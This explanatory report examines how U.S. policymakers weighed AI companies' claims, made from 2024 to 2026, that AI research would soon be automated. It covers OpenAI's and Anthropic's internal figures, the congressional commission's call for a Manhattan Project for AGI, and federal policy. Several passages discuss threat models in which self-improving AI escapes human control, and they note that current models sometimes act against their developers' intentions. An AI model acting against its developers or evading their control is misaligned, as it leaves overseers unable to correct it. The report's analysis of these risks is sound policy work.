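# How governments responded to AI companies' claims that AI research will soon be automated, 2024 to 2026

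## What developers said about automating AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. Between 2024 and 2026, some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, made it a stated goal. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced target dates for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on how much of its own research and engineering Claude already did. Legislators, executive agencies and international scientific panels then had to decide how much weight to give these companies' forecasts, given that the companies benefit when people believe the forecasts.

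Companies and journalists use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Full automation means that AI research needs no human researchers. Recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, is a loop in which each AI system builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, uses the phrase in roughly this sense. Some companies count any contribution by AI to improving a model, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Recursive self-improvement in that sense is not new. John Thickstun, a Cornell University computer scientist quoted by ABC News, pointed out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (January 2026) applies the phrase to something different, models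 that go on learning after their training ends.

An intelligence explosion is the very fast growth in AI capability that such a loop might cause. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) traces the idea to 1966, when a computing pioneer predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines. Researchers disagree about whether the loop would cause such growth.

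Two more terms describe how capable a system is, regardless of who or what built it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all mental work, though definitions vary widely. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at almost everything. Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so an official document with those words in its title may be about ordinary software. The change also affected the name of the Commerce Department's center for testing advanced AI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center, originally the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It now appears on the website of its parent agency, NIST, as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence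 (CAISSI)*.

### How the loop would work

A developer gives part of its research to its current model, so the same staff can test more ideas or test them sooner. Some of those ideas produce a better model, which does a larger share of the research in the next round. If each round's gain more than makes up for the problems getting harder, the rounds get shorter and progress accelerates. Otherwise, each round still brings some improvement, but less than the one before.

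A shortage of computing power can hold back the automation of AI research. Experiments run on expensive chips, so even if a model generates a hundred ideas for experiments in a morning, they can't be tested until computing power is available. People also have to check the results. At Anthropic, human code review became the new bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the Anthropic report, connect that experience to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If a share *p* of the work runs *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes up half of a research team's time and AI makes it eight times faster. The team would then work about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the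 team could only double its speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. To go beyond that, AI would also have to reduce the time the team spends choosing experiments, interpreting them, and waiting for chips.

### OpenAI's dated targets

In a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). The second system would be able to handle entire research projects autonomously (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

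Altman called it only "plausible" that the company would hit the two dates, though he also described the goals as the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research program, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). By January, Axios was reporting without that qualification that OpenAI was building the automated researcher by March 2028. The 2028 goal is not strictly a forecast of recursive self-improvement. A system that can carry out a research project from start to finish is a long step toward one that designs its own successor, but people could still be choosing the projects and deciding what goes into the next model.

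On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described the company's new coding model as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". The team used early versions of the model for more modest tasks: debugging its training run, managing its deployment and diagnosing test results. Engineers also had it track down the cause of certain software bugs. When one researcher wanted to know how much more work the model was getting done per turn, the model wrote simple text classifiers, ran them over the session logs and reported the results. This work was useful, and OpenAI said it had greatly sped up its teams. But headlines that said Codex had built itself went too far, as Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) argued the same day, because other software firms were already using AI for much the same tasks.

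OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had met the September target "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It kept the March 2028 goal.

The supporting data show heavy use of AI more clearly than they show research ability. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labor (an agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools). The median researcher by usage used more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices outside customers pay. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record, though the company noted that its supply of computing power had also grown. Over the previous six months, more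 than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with "under human direction", but these tasks are much shorter than a few days, and high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents produced.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticized OpenAI for choosing the goal, defining it, measuring its own progress and then judging whether it had succeeded. This doesn't show that OpenAI's judgment was wrong, but without independent tests of research ability, the claim that it met its target rests on its own definition and data.

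### Anthropic's figures and what they count

Anthropic set no such dates. Its report of 4 June 2026 warned that recursive self-improvement was neither here yet nor inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". In support it offered numbers from inside the company, and two of them traveled widely. As of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. And in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The report's introduction compares with 2021–2025 instead, a slightly different baseline, since output had already begun to climb in 2025.)

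The first number shows who wrote the code and the second counts lines of code, so neither measures how fast AI research is going. Favaro and Clark called the second "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was lower: about four times as much output with Anthropic's newest model as without any AI. The report said the true figure was probably somewhat lower still.

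There are good reasons to be wary of such polls. In May METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers of this kind. In August Anthropic published an estimate of its research speed, which is closer to what a policymaker would want to know. It said AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving at twice the speed it would have without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By that estimate, eight times as much code came with less than double the research speed,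 which is about the kind of gap Amdahl's law would lead one to expect.

The June report also has evidence on research, as distinct from coding. In one recurring test, Anthropic asks a model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The goal and scoring are fixed in advance, and Anthropic cautioned against reading the result as a real-world training speedup.

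In a second experiment, Claude-based agents worked more independently on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

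There is less evidence about whether models can choose problems well, a skill researchers call taste or judgment. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The model's idea was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The increase is evidence of improvement, but the 64% is not evidence that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because the sample consists of moments when the researchers had made mistakes. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models' ideas were judged better only about 20% of the time.

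By September Anthropic was reporting a broader measure. It said Claude now "led" 26% of its model research and development, up from none in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). Leading meant completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervised. About 90% of the work involved at least "collaboration", meaning that Claude did large chunks under close direction. These figures are shares of tasks, and the pace of research may depend on the tasks AI takes over last.

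### Near, fast and dangerous

Officials who discussed these statements often conflated three claims that need separate evidence: that automation is near, that it will greatly speed up AI progress, and that this is dangerous.

How close AI research is to being automated depends on how much automation one means. Supervised automation had clearly arrived by autumn 2026. The evidence that full automation is near comes from extrapolation, and the experts ABC News consulted interpreted it differently. Thickstun said that past attempts to have models train and improve other models had brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thought the companies were now much closer to such leaps and cited Anthropic's own charts.

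How quickly AI will progress is probably the least settled of the three questions. Clark told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, that progress would "speed up in coming years" and that he wanted lawmakers to know. OpenAI was more guarded, and expected overall progress to lag behind its figures on coding and experiments. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found no consensus among experts on whether automation would make progress accelerate or level off. It judged an intelligence explosion hard either to detect in advance or to rule out. Progress could be slow even with full automation if there were too few chips. Research could also accelerate substantially before it was fully automated, a possibility that METR faulted Anthropic's earlier risk report for overlooking.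 A government that watched only for full automation might therefore miss the acceleration.

The argument that automating AI research is dangerous is mainly about control. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and Favaro and Clark feared that such faults could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors, until people lose control. Faster development makes this worse by leaving less time to notice a fault, though faults could also build up over slow generations. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, but argued that an automated researcher could also work on safety. In a 2025 survey that Semafor cited, 23 of 25 AI experts thought that automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called the risk severe and urgent. The sample was very small, and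 agreeing that an explosion could happen does not imply a date or a probability.

How an official should respond depends heavily on which of the three claims they accept. Someone who believes all of them has a reason to slow the work down, or at least to watch it closely, while someone who believes that automation is near and fast but gives little thought to the danger has a reason to automate AI research before others do.

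## The 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the United States race to build AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to investigate how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. It has twelve members and reports every year. It can't spend money or make rules, so its influence depends on whether lawmakers take its advice. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Anna Tong of Reuters described it as known for hawkish proposals.

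The first recommendation in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published on 19 November, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, but it contained 32 recommendations, so the vote is weak evidence of how strongly each of them felt about AGI.

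The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the money to pay for them. It also asked for the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the system that ranks defense orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders ahead of other orders, military or commercial, which could matter as much as the money when a chipmaker has a long waiting list.

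The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". An AI that matched a competent professional in every field would meet the first standard, but it would fail the second if the best mathematicians could still beat it at mathematics. The second standard is close to superintelligence, so officials running the program would need to know which of the two they were funding.

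The recommendation named no budget, lead agency or deadline. It also attached no safety or security conditions to the money.

### Where the idea came from

People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might run one. The idea reached a wider public in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner published the long essay *Situational Awareness*. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling superintelligent AI. The company fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, according to a course page at Aalborg University. He later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion.

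Aschenbrenner's argument begins with the automation of AI research. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that automated researchers could fit ten years of algorithmic progress into less than one. He estimated that the gain would be equivalent to at least 100,000 times as much computing power. He acknowledged that a shortage of computing power for experiments and the growing difficulty of the problems might get in the way, but he doubted that either would definitively slow progress. The rest of the essay depends on this step, and CSET found no expert consensus on it in January 2026.

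Aschenbrenner then argued that faster research would bring military dominance. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, also from *Situational Awareness*, he used the 1991 Gulf War as his example. A coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war, in which Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and the coalition lost 31. If superintelligence packed decades of military research into a few years, he argued, a country only a year or two ahead could have a similar advantage.

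Aschenbrenner predicted in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that startups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that Washington would not leave such a powerful weapon under a chief executive's command. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He presented this mainly as a forecast, which can't be checked yet, but he also thought the government should start early.

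*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises about what AI will be able to do and how much it will matter to military competition, but disputes that a government takeover follows from them. That objection seems right, because a technology can be vital to defense without the state running its development. The United States, for example, buys its fighter jets from private companies.

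The essay's influence on the Commission is plausible but unproven. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken recalled what he had told his colleagues when he "put this idea on the table", but he did not mention Aschenbrenner. The Commission had also been looking at AI before the essay came out, including at its February 2024 hearing, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), where another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, gave an opening statement.

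Helberg, who spoke for the proposal in the press when it was published, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military and stood to gain from more federal spending on AI. Tong reported that OpenAI had released its own blueprint for US AI strategy the week before, in which it also asked for more government funding. The recommendation rested on the assumption that AGI was near enough to race for, but it cited no company's forecast of when AGI would arrive.

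### The evidence that China was racing

Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." The published evidence supports the weaker claim that China wanted to lead the world in AI and was spending heavily to get there.

The report's third chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), contains that evidence. By one estimate it cites, state-led investment in China's chip industry since 2014 had passed $150 billion. Chinese government departments also planned to raise the country's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. Yet the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind the leaders in producing the most advanced logic chips in volume. Estimates of the gap in models varied more. Alibaba's chairman said in April 2024 that Chinese firms were at least two years behind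 their American peers, but by June some analysts thought two Chinese models had roughly caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures. The Commission summarized China's position as "mixed success".

Those figures describe what China could do, but a race to AGI also requires an intention to build it, and the chapter offers little evidence of one. China's 2017 AI strategy aimed at world leadership in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, and a 2024 initiative called "AI+" aimed to bring digital technology into traditional industries. Of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from a few months of 2020, 119 appeared to involve AI, most often for autonomous vehicles. About 50 companies were developing models, so many that Baidu's chief executive complained of wasted computing power. A government making an all-out attempt at AGI would probably concentrate its scarce chips in a few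 projects, but the chapter describes a much more scattered effort.

As soon as the report came out, critics objected that it discussed AGI only in its recommendations, not in its analysis of China. They also found basic errors. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a "closed model" when it is a company. These errors don't affect the comparison of the two countries, but they suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the draft.

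The critics cited the "missile gap" of the late 1950s as a precedent. American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, and the warnings helped justify a large military buildup. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four such missiles when the Americans had dozens.

Helberg said that China was already racing to build AGI, which even Aschenbrenner had not claimed. Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI, and advised the United States to plan on the assumption that it would.

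The commissioners may have known more than they published, since they received classified briefings and could put what they learned into a classified annex. But Kuiken did not hint at secret evidence when he defended the proposal. He told Axios that the United States should assume it could be surprised at any time by how far China had come, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to find out.

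This is a reasonable way to think about some threats, since a country that waits for certainty may find out too late. That reasoning gained some support in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came much closer to the leading American models than many in Washington had expected. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, found the timing helpful because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. The model was good evidence of Chinese ability, but it didn't show that Beijing had ordered a race to AGI.

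If China had not started a race, an American crash program might persuade it to start one, which could shrink the lead the program was meant to protect. Kuiken's argument for acting without proof holds only if this risk is smaller than the risk of being surprised, and the Commission did not compare the two.

USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a later paper by the Commission's own research staff, describes a different kind of competition, over open models, which anyone can download, and the data that China collects by using them throughout its factories. It argues that China could build an advantage in its physical economy even if controls on the chips used to train AI succeed. This doesn't rule out a Chinese AGI effort, but it means that reaching AGI first might not settle the contest.

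### How well the comparison fits

The Manhattan Project's scientists knew from physics roughly what a bomb had to do, and a test explosion could show whether they had succeeded. Even so, officials moved slowly. Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first research funding, which was only $6,000, and that the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941.

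AGI has no agreed definition and no equivalent of the Manhattan Project's test explosion. This would make a government contract awkward, because the companies doing the work would also be best placed to announce that they had finished it, as OpenAI did with its "research intern". A government buying AGI would need its own test before signing a contract.

Kuiken defended the comparison by noting that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with industry. They had, but the government owned the main wartime plants and the bomb. Private companies still make parts for nuclear weapons, as Aschenbrenner noted, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. AI developers, by contrast, normally keep their models and sell access to them. Kuiken said he would rather the US government had AGI than China's, but under the Commission's plan the US government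 might have only a contract with a company that had it. The commissioners left open who would own the system and who would decide when to use it.

Secrecy would also be hard to reproduce. The wartime government hid the bomb project from most of Congress and even from the vice president, an example Aschenbrenner did not want to repeat. AI companies sell their models to the public, and some publish them for anyone to download. The USCC cited a newspaper report that Chinese developers relied almost entirely on open American systems as the foundation for their own. Even the Manhattan Project's secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly for long, because the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949 with help from spies.

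Government funding would also play a different role. No private market would have paid for an atomic bomb in 1942, so the Manhattan Project could not have existed without the state. By 2024 investors were already paying for frontier AI, so public contracts might speed up the work or might pay companies for what they would have done anyway. Helberg called electricity a significant bottleneck and gave faster permits for data centers as an example of how a public-private partnership could help, but faster permits do not require a Manhattan Project.

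### Conditions for a centralized project

Aschenbrenner wanted a national project partly because he thought private companies could not handle superintelligence safely. He attached demanding conditions to it, and the Commission's recommendation included almost none of them.

He put security first because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, has the whole system. Under his plan, the core researchers would go through extreme vetting and constant monitoring and work in rooms built for classified material, while the government would guard the data centers. He thought the project's safety also depended on this security, because one developer's precautions do little good if a less careful rival has stolen the same model.

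He also wanted a chain of command under democratic control, with Senate confirmation for key officials. The United States would bring allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea into the project. It would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety commitments.

The last condition was time, because Aschenbrenner thought the project might have to pause for perhaps six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or devote much of its computing power to safety research. It could do so with a two-year lead, but probably not with a two-month one. This is his best argument for racing, since the winner would have time to be careful. But the lead has to last through the race, and somebody has to be willing to use it for safety. He admitted that he was not confident a government project would make such decisions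 competently.

Aschenbrenner's critics thought he had dismissed the alternatives too quickly. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that he gave too little thought to a pause and was too pessimistic about international cooperation. *Panda vs. Eagle* agrees with much of his analysis but holds that cooperating with China would serve American interests better, in part because AGI may not be controllable, in which case building it first would not protect the United States.

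The 2025 study *America's Superintelligence Project* examined how a national effort could work in practice and how it could fail. It drew on twelve months of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, constitutional lawyers and people at the leading AI companies. It concluded that setting up and securing such a project would not be easy. The list of interviewees suggests that the Commission had left out a lot. Under the Commission's proposal, a company could win a contract without showing that it could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the result.

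When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken said there were "definitely risks along the way" and that the country would have to confront them. He gave no condition that a company would have to meet first. His answer dealt with which government should have AGI rather than whether anyone could control it.

### What Congress and the White House did

Congress had not funded such a program by the end of 2025. Axios reported that in February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting their report to lawmakers and officials, while Congress was mostly occupied with a budget bill.

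President Trump used the same comparison for a different purpose on 24 November 2025, when he ordered the Genesis Mission, a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The order refers to the administration's AI Action Plan but never mentions AGI. It tells the Energy Department to combine federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models in a single platform and use them on problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department said it aimed to double the productivity and impact of American research (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation*, 2025).

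Genesis does involve automating research. The order calls for AI agents that test hypotheses and run parts of the scientific process, and for laboratories where AI directs the experiments. Better chips from such work could eventually speed up AI development. But the main aim is to apply AI to science rather than to build a more capable general system. The government owns the platform, and outside partners must meet rules on vetting, cybersecurity and export controls. The order provided no new money, since only Congress can appropriate funds. It gave the Energy Department 270 days to seek an initial demonstration on at least one problem, subject to available appropriations.

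Congress addressed AGI in the annual defense authorization act, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1535 required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). A similar Senate bill, listed by Congress Docket as *S. 2604*, would have named it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee and put the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge.

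The committee must forecast how AI will develop, assess what adversaries are doing and write policies for managing the risks, including those of systems that approach AGI. The act does not define AGI, as Lawfare pointed out, so the committee will have to decide what counts as AGI. Even so, Congress has asked for much of the analysis that the Commission left out when it recommended a race to build AGI. The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027.

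## How the Trump administration put AI dominance before catastrophic risk in 2025

On 24 October 2024, less than a month before the Commission recommended a race to AGI, President Biden gave the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department the job of checking whether AI systems could build dangerous AI systems. Under his national security memorandum, the institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their public release.

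The tests had to assess whether a model could aid cyberattacks or speed up the development of biological and chemical weapons. The White House (2024) also lists two less familiar abilities: to "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and to "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities".

"Such capabilities" are the dangerous ones on the list. The tests therefore covered a model that could build and release a second model specialized in cyberattacks, but not one that was only good at AI research, although a more capable successor would probably be better at cyberattacks too. The institute could add other risks as it identified them, so it was free to test for research ability in general. Biden also asked it for ways to measure models' skill at science, mathematics, coding and reasoning, all of which AI research requires.

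The testing was voluntary and covered models intended for public release. A company could use a new model for its own research for months before anyone outside tested it. The institute's first report to the president was due after 270 days, by which time Biden would be out of office.

### Trump's first orders and Vance's speech in Paris

Donald Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, issued in October 2023, on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The memorandum was a separate document, so revoking the order did not by itself cancel the testing. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI with systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend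 or revise whatever conflicted with the new policy, and write an action plan, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach to foreign leaders at a summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of the conference a couple of years before. He told them the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and that he thought excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off (Vance 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

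He was also suspicious of companies that asked for rules. He said that when a "massive incumbent" wants safety regulations, political leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. That is a sensible question to ask of any company, but answering it doesn't establish whether the danger is real.

Vance predicted that AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings". He thought industry leaders who talked about replacing workers had missed the point. Yet some of those leaders were trying to build systems that could do their own researchers' jobs, and he gave no reason to think they would fail. He did say that AI could not take off unless the world built the energy infrastructure to support it, but that argument is about how fast AI would advance.

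Vance promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, and near the end of his speech he said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window". Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, hoped in *Emergency blog post* that the promise pointed to agreement between the parties on security. He thought Vance's remark about safety plausibly meant that any rules should be very light.

### METR's warning about AI research

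The White House invited the public to comment on its coming action plan. METR, an independent group that evaluates frontier models but sells none, replied on 15 March that AI systems were improving at AI research "in a feedback loop that could be very destabilizing". The administration published the plan four months later.

METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) reported that AI systems matched the 37th percentile of human experts on RE-Bench, METR's collection of research engineering tasks. It also reported that the length of tasks AI could complete, measured by the time an expert would need, had grown more than a hundredfold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes. If the trend continued, AI would handle month-long tasks at or above expert level within another five years.

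The RE-Bench result is better evidence than a chief executive's prediction because METR compared AI scores with human scores. But it measures skill at set tasks, so it doesn't show how much faster research inside a company is going. The five-year projection is an extrapolation. METR partly supported its wider case for preparing with statements from AI executives, including Altman's claim that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, so some of what it gave the government was the industry's own forecast.

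METR gave two main reasons for concern. AI might improve faster than its developers could safely manage, and people might lose control over the pace and direction of the work. A hostile state or criminal group could also steal an automated researcher and use it to build specialized harmful systems, which would push everyone else into rushed decisions.

METR's main suggestion was that the government ask leading developers how much of their research they had automated, which an official could have done without believing any forecast. One possible indicator was the ratio of computing to labor in a company's research spending, which should rise as machines take over the work. METR also wanted NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, to take the lead in writing standards for measuring dangerous abilities, including the ability to automate AI research. It thought existing agencies could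 do this without an entirely new regulatory framework.

### What the Action Plan did about frontier risks

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI, which he said would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The institute's function changed less than the new name suggests. Biden had made it the main government contact for developers who offered their models for voluntary testing, and slides from NIST (2025) describe much the same role for CAISI.

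"Demonstrable" is an awkward standard for AI research automation. A tester can show that today's model helps with a cyberattack, but the danger in recursive self-improvement comes mostly from later systems. A center that waited for a demonstration might get one only after self-improvement had already begun.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July. The plan begins, "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and most of it is about winning that race through less regulation, more data centers and power plants, and exports of American AI. The administration told agencies with AI-related funding to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where the money went.

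The plan has more on catastrophic risk than this opening suggests. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which gives the full text, acknowledges that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". The plan assigns CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear, radiological or explosive weapons. It also asks agencies to recruit leading AI researchers to keep the government's tests up to date.

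The White House conceded that the inner workings of frontier models were "poorly understood". It proposed a program under the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to study why models behave as they do, how to control them and how to make them withstand attack. It also addressed securing data centers, protecting AI companies from hackers and insiders, and preparing for accidents involving AI. Anthropic welcomed the safety testing but said the country still needed strict export controls and transparency rules.

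None of the plan's recommended actions dealt with AI that automates AI research. The risks that CAISI was to look for in American models did not include acting maliciously without human direction or building other dangerous models, the two abilities that set Biden's list apart. CAISI was to check foreign systems for hidden backdoors and "other malicious behavior", and the DARPA program might help control domestic ones. But research on controlling models doesn't show whether companies are close to automating their work.

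The administration told intelligence and other agencies to collect and share information on foreign frontier AI projects, but proposed no similar way to track research automation at home. It intended to use a Census Bureau survey that METR had recommended expanding, but to study AI's effect on jobs. The plan discussed automated research only as a benefit to other sciences, an idea that the Genesis Mission took further in November.

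### Sacks's case against a rapid takeoff

David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the administration's fullest reply to forecasts that AI would improve itself. "The Doomer narratives were wrong", he wrote on X in a post that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) dates to 9 August 2025. By "Doomers" he meant people who expected a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence".

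Sacks argued that if one model were improving itself rapidly, its lead should grow. Instead, the leading models had similar test scores, and each company kept overtaking the others with its latest release. Models were also developing different strengths, in areas such as coding and mathematics, while the theory predicted a single model that was best at everything.

He added that AI was "still at zero" at setting its own objectives, and that people had to supply context, write detailed prompts, check the output and repeat the process to get anything of business value. He concluded from this that predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI.

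Sacks saw a healthy market in which five large American companies were competing hard and cheaper open models could do most of what the best ones did. He was more afraid of an alliance between the state and one dominant company, which could use AI for censorship and control. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced his post in full and agreed that the latest models counted against the more extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian. Sacks himself wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

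His description of the market was largely right for 2025. No company had pulled far ahead of its competitors, which by then included China's DeepSeek. His point about specialization is weaker, because coding and mathematics are among the skills that AI research needs most. A model that was only average at conversation could still contribute a great deal to building its successor.

But Sacks's conclusion goes further than this evidence supports. A stable gap between companies shows that no single one has pulled ahead, without showing how fast they are all improving. If several developers automated their research at about the same time, or quickly learned each other's methods, their models could stay close in capability while progress accelerated.

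The early stages of automation would also be hard to see from outside. By Amdahl's law, if AI took over a tenth of the work and did it instantly, research would go only about 11% faster. A gain that small would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between model releases. Benchmark scores from August 2025 could therefore be evidence against a takeoff already under way, but only very weak evidence against one a few years off.

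The dates in the better-known forecasts had not yet passed. Aschenbrenner's were still more than a year away, and Amodei had predicted AI smarter than almost all humans for 2026 or 2027. In June 2025 Altman had written about a "gentle singularity", in which researchers used AI to help them build better AI. According to Fortune (2025), he made clear that this was not yet fully automated self-improvement. Sacks could fairly criticize anyone who thought one company would already be far ahead by that summer, but he hadn't refuted Aschenbrenner, Amodei or Altman.

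Events in 2026 gave each side some support. Anthropic's cautious August estimate of its research speed and the frequent human interventions at OpenAI were consistent with Sacks's view of AI as a tool that needs supervision. Both companies reported heavy use of AI in their research, but neither had clearly pulled far ahead of the other.

Later evidence fits his claim about objectives less well. Between February and September 2026, Claude went from leading none of Anthropic's model research to leading about a quarter of it. People still set the goals and supervised, but Claude's share of the work between the first instruction and the final check was growing quickly. The government's position also changed in 2026, when the White House began to control the release of powerful models.

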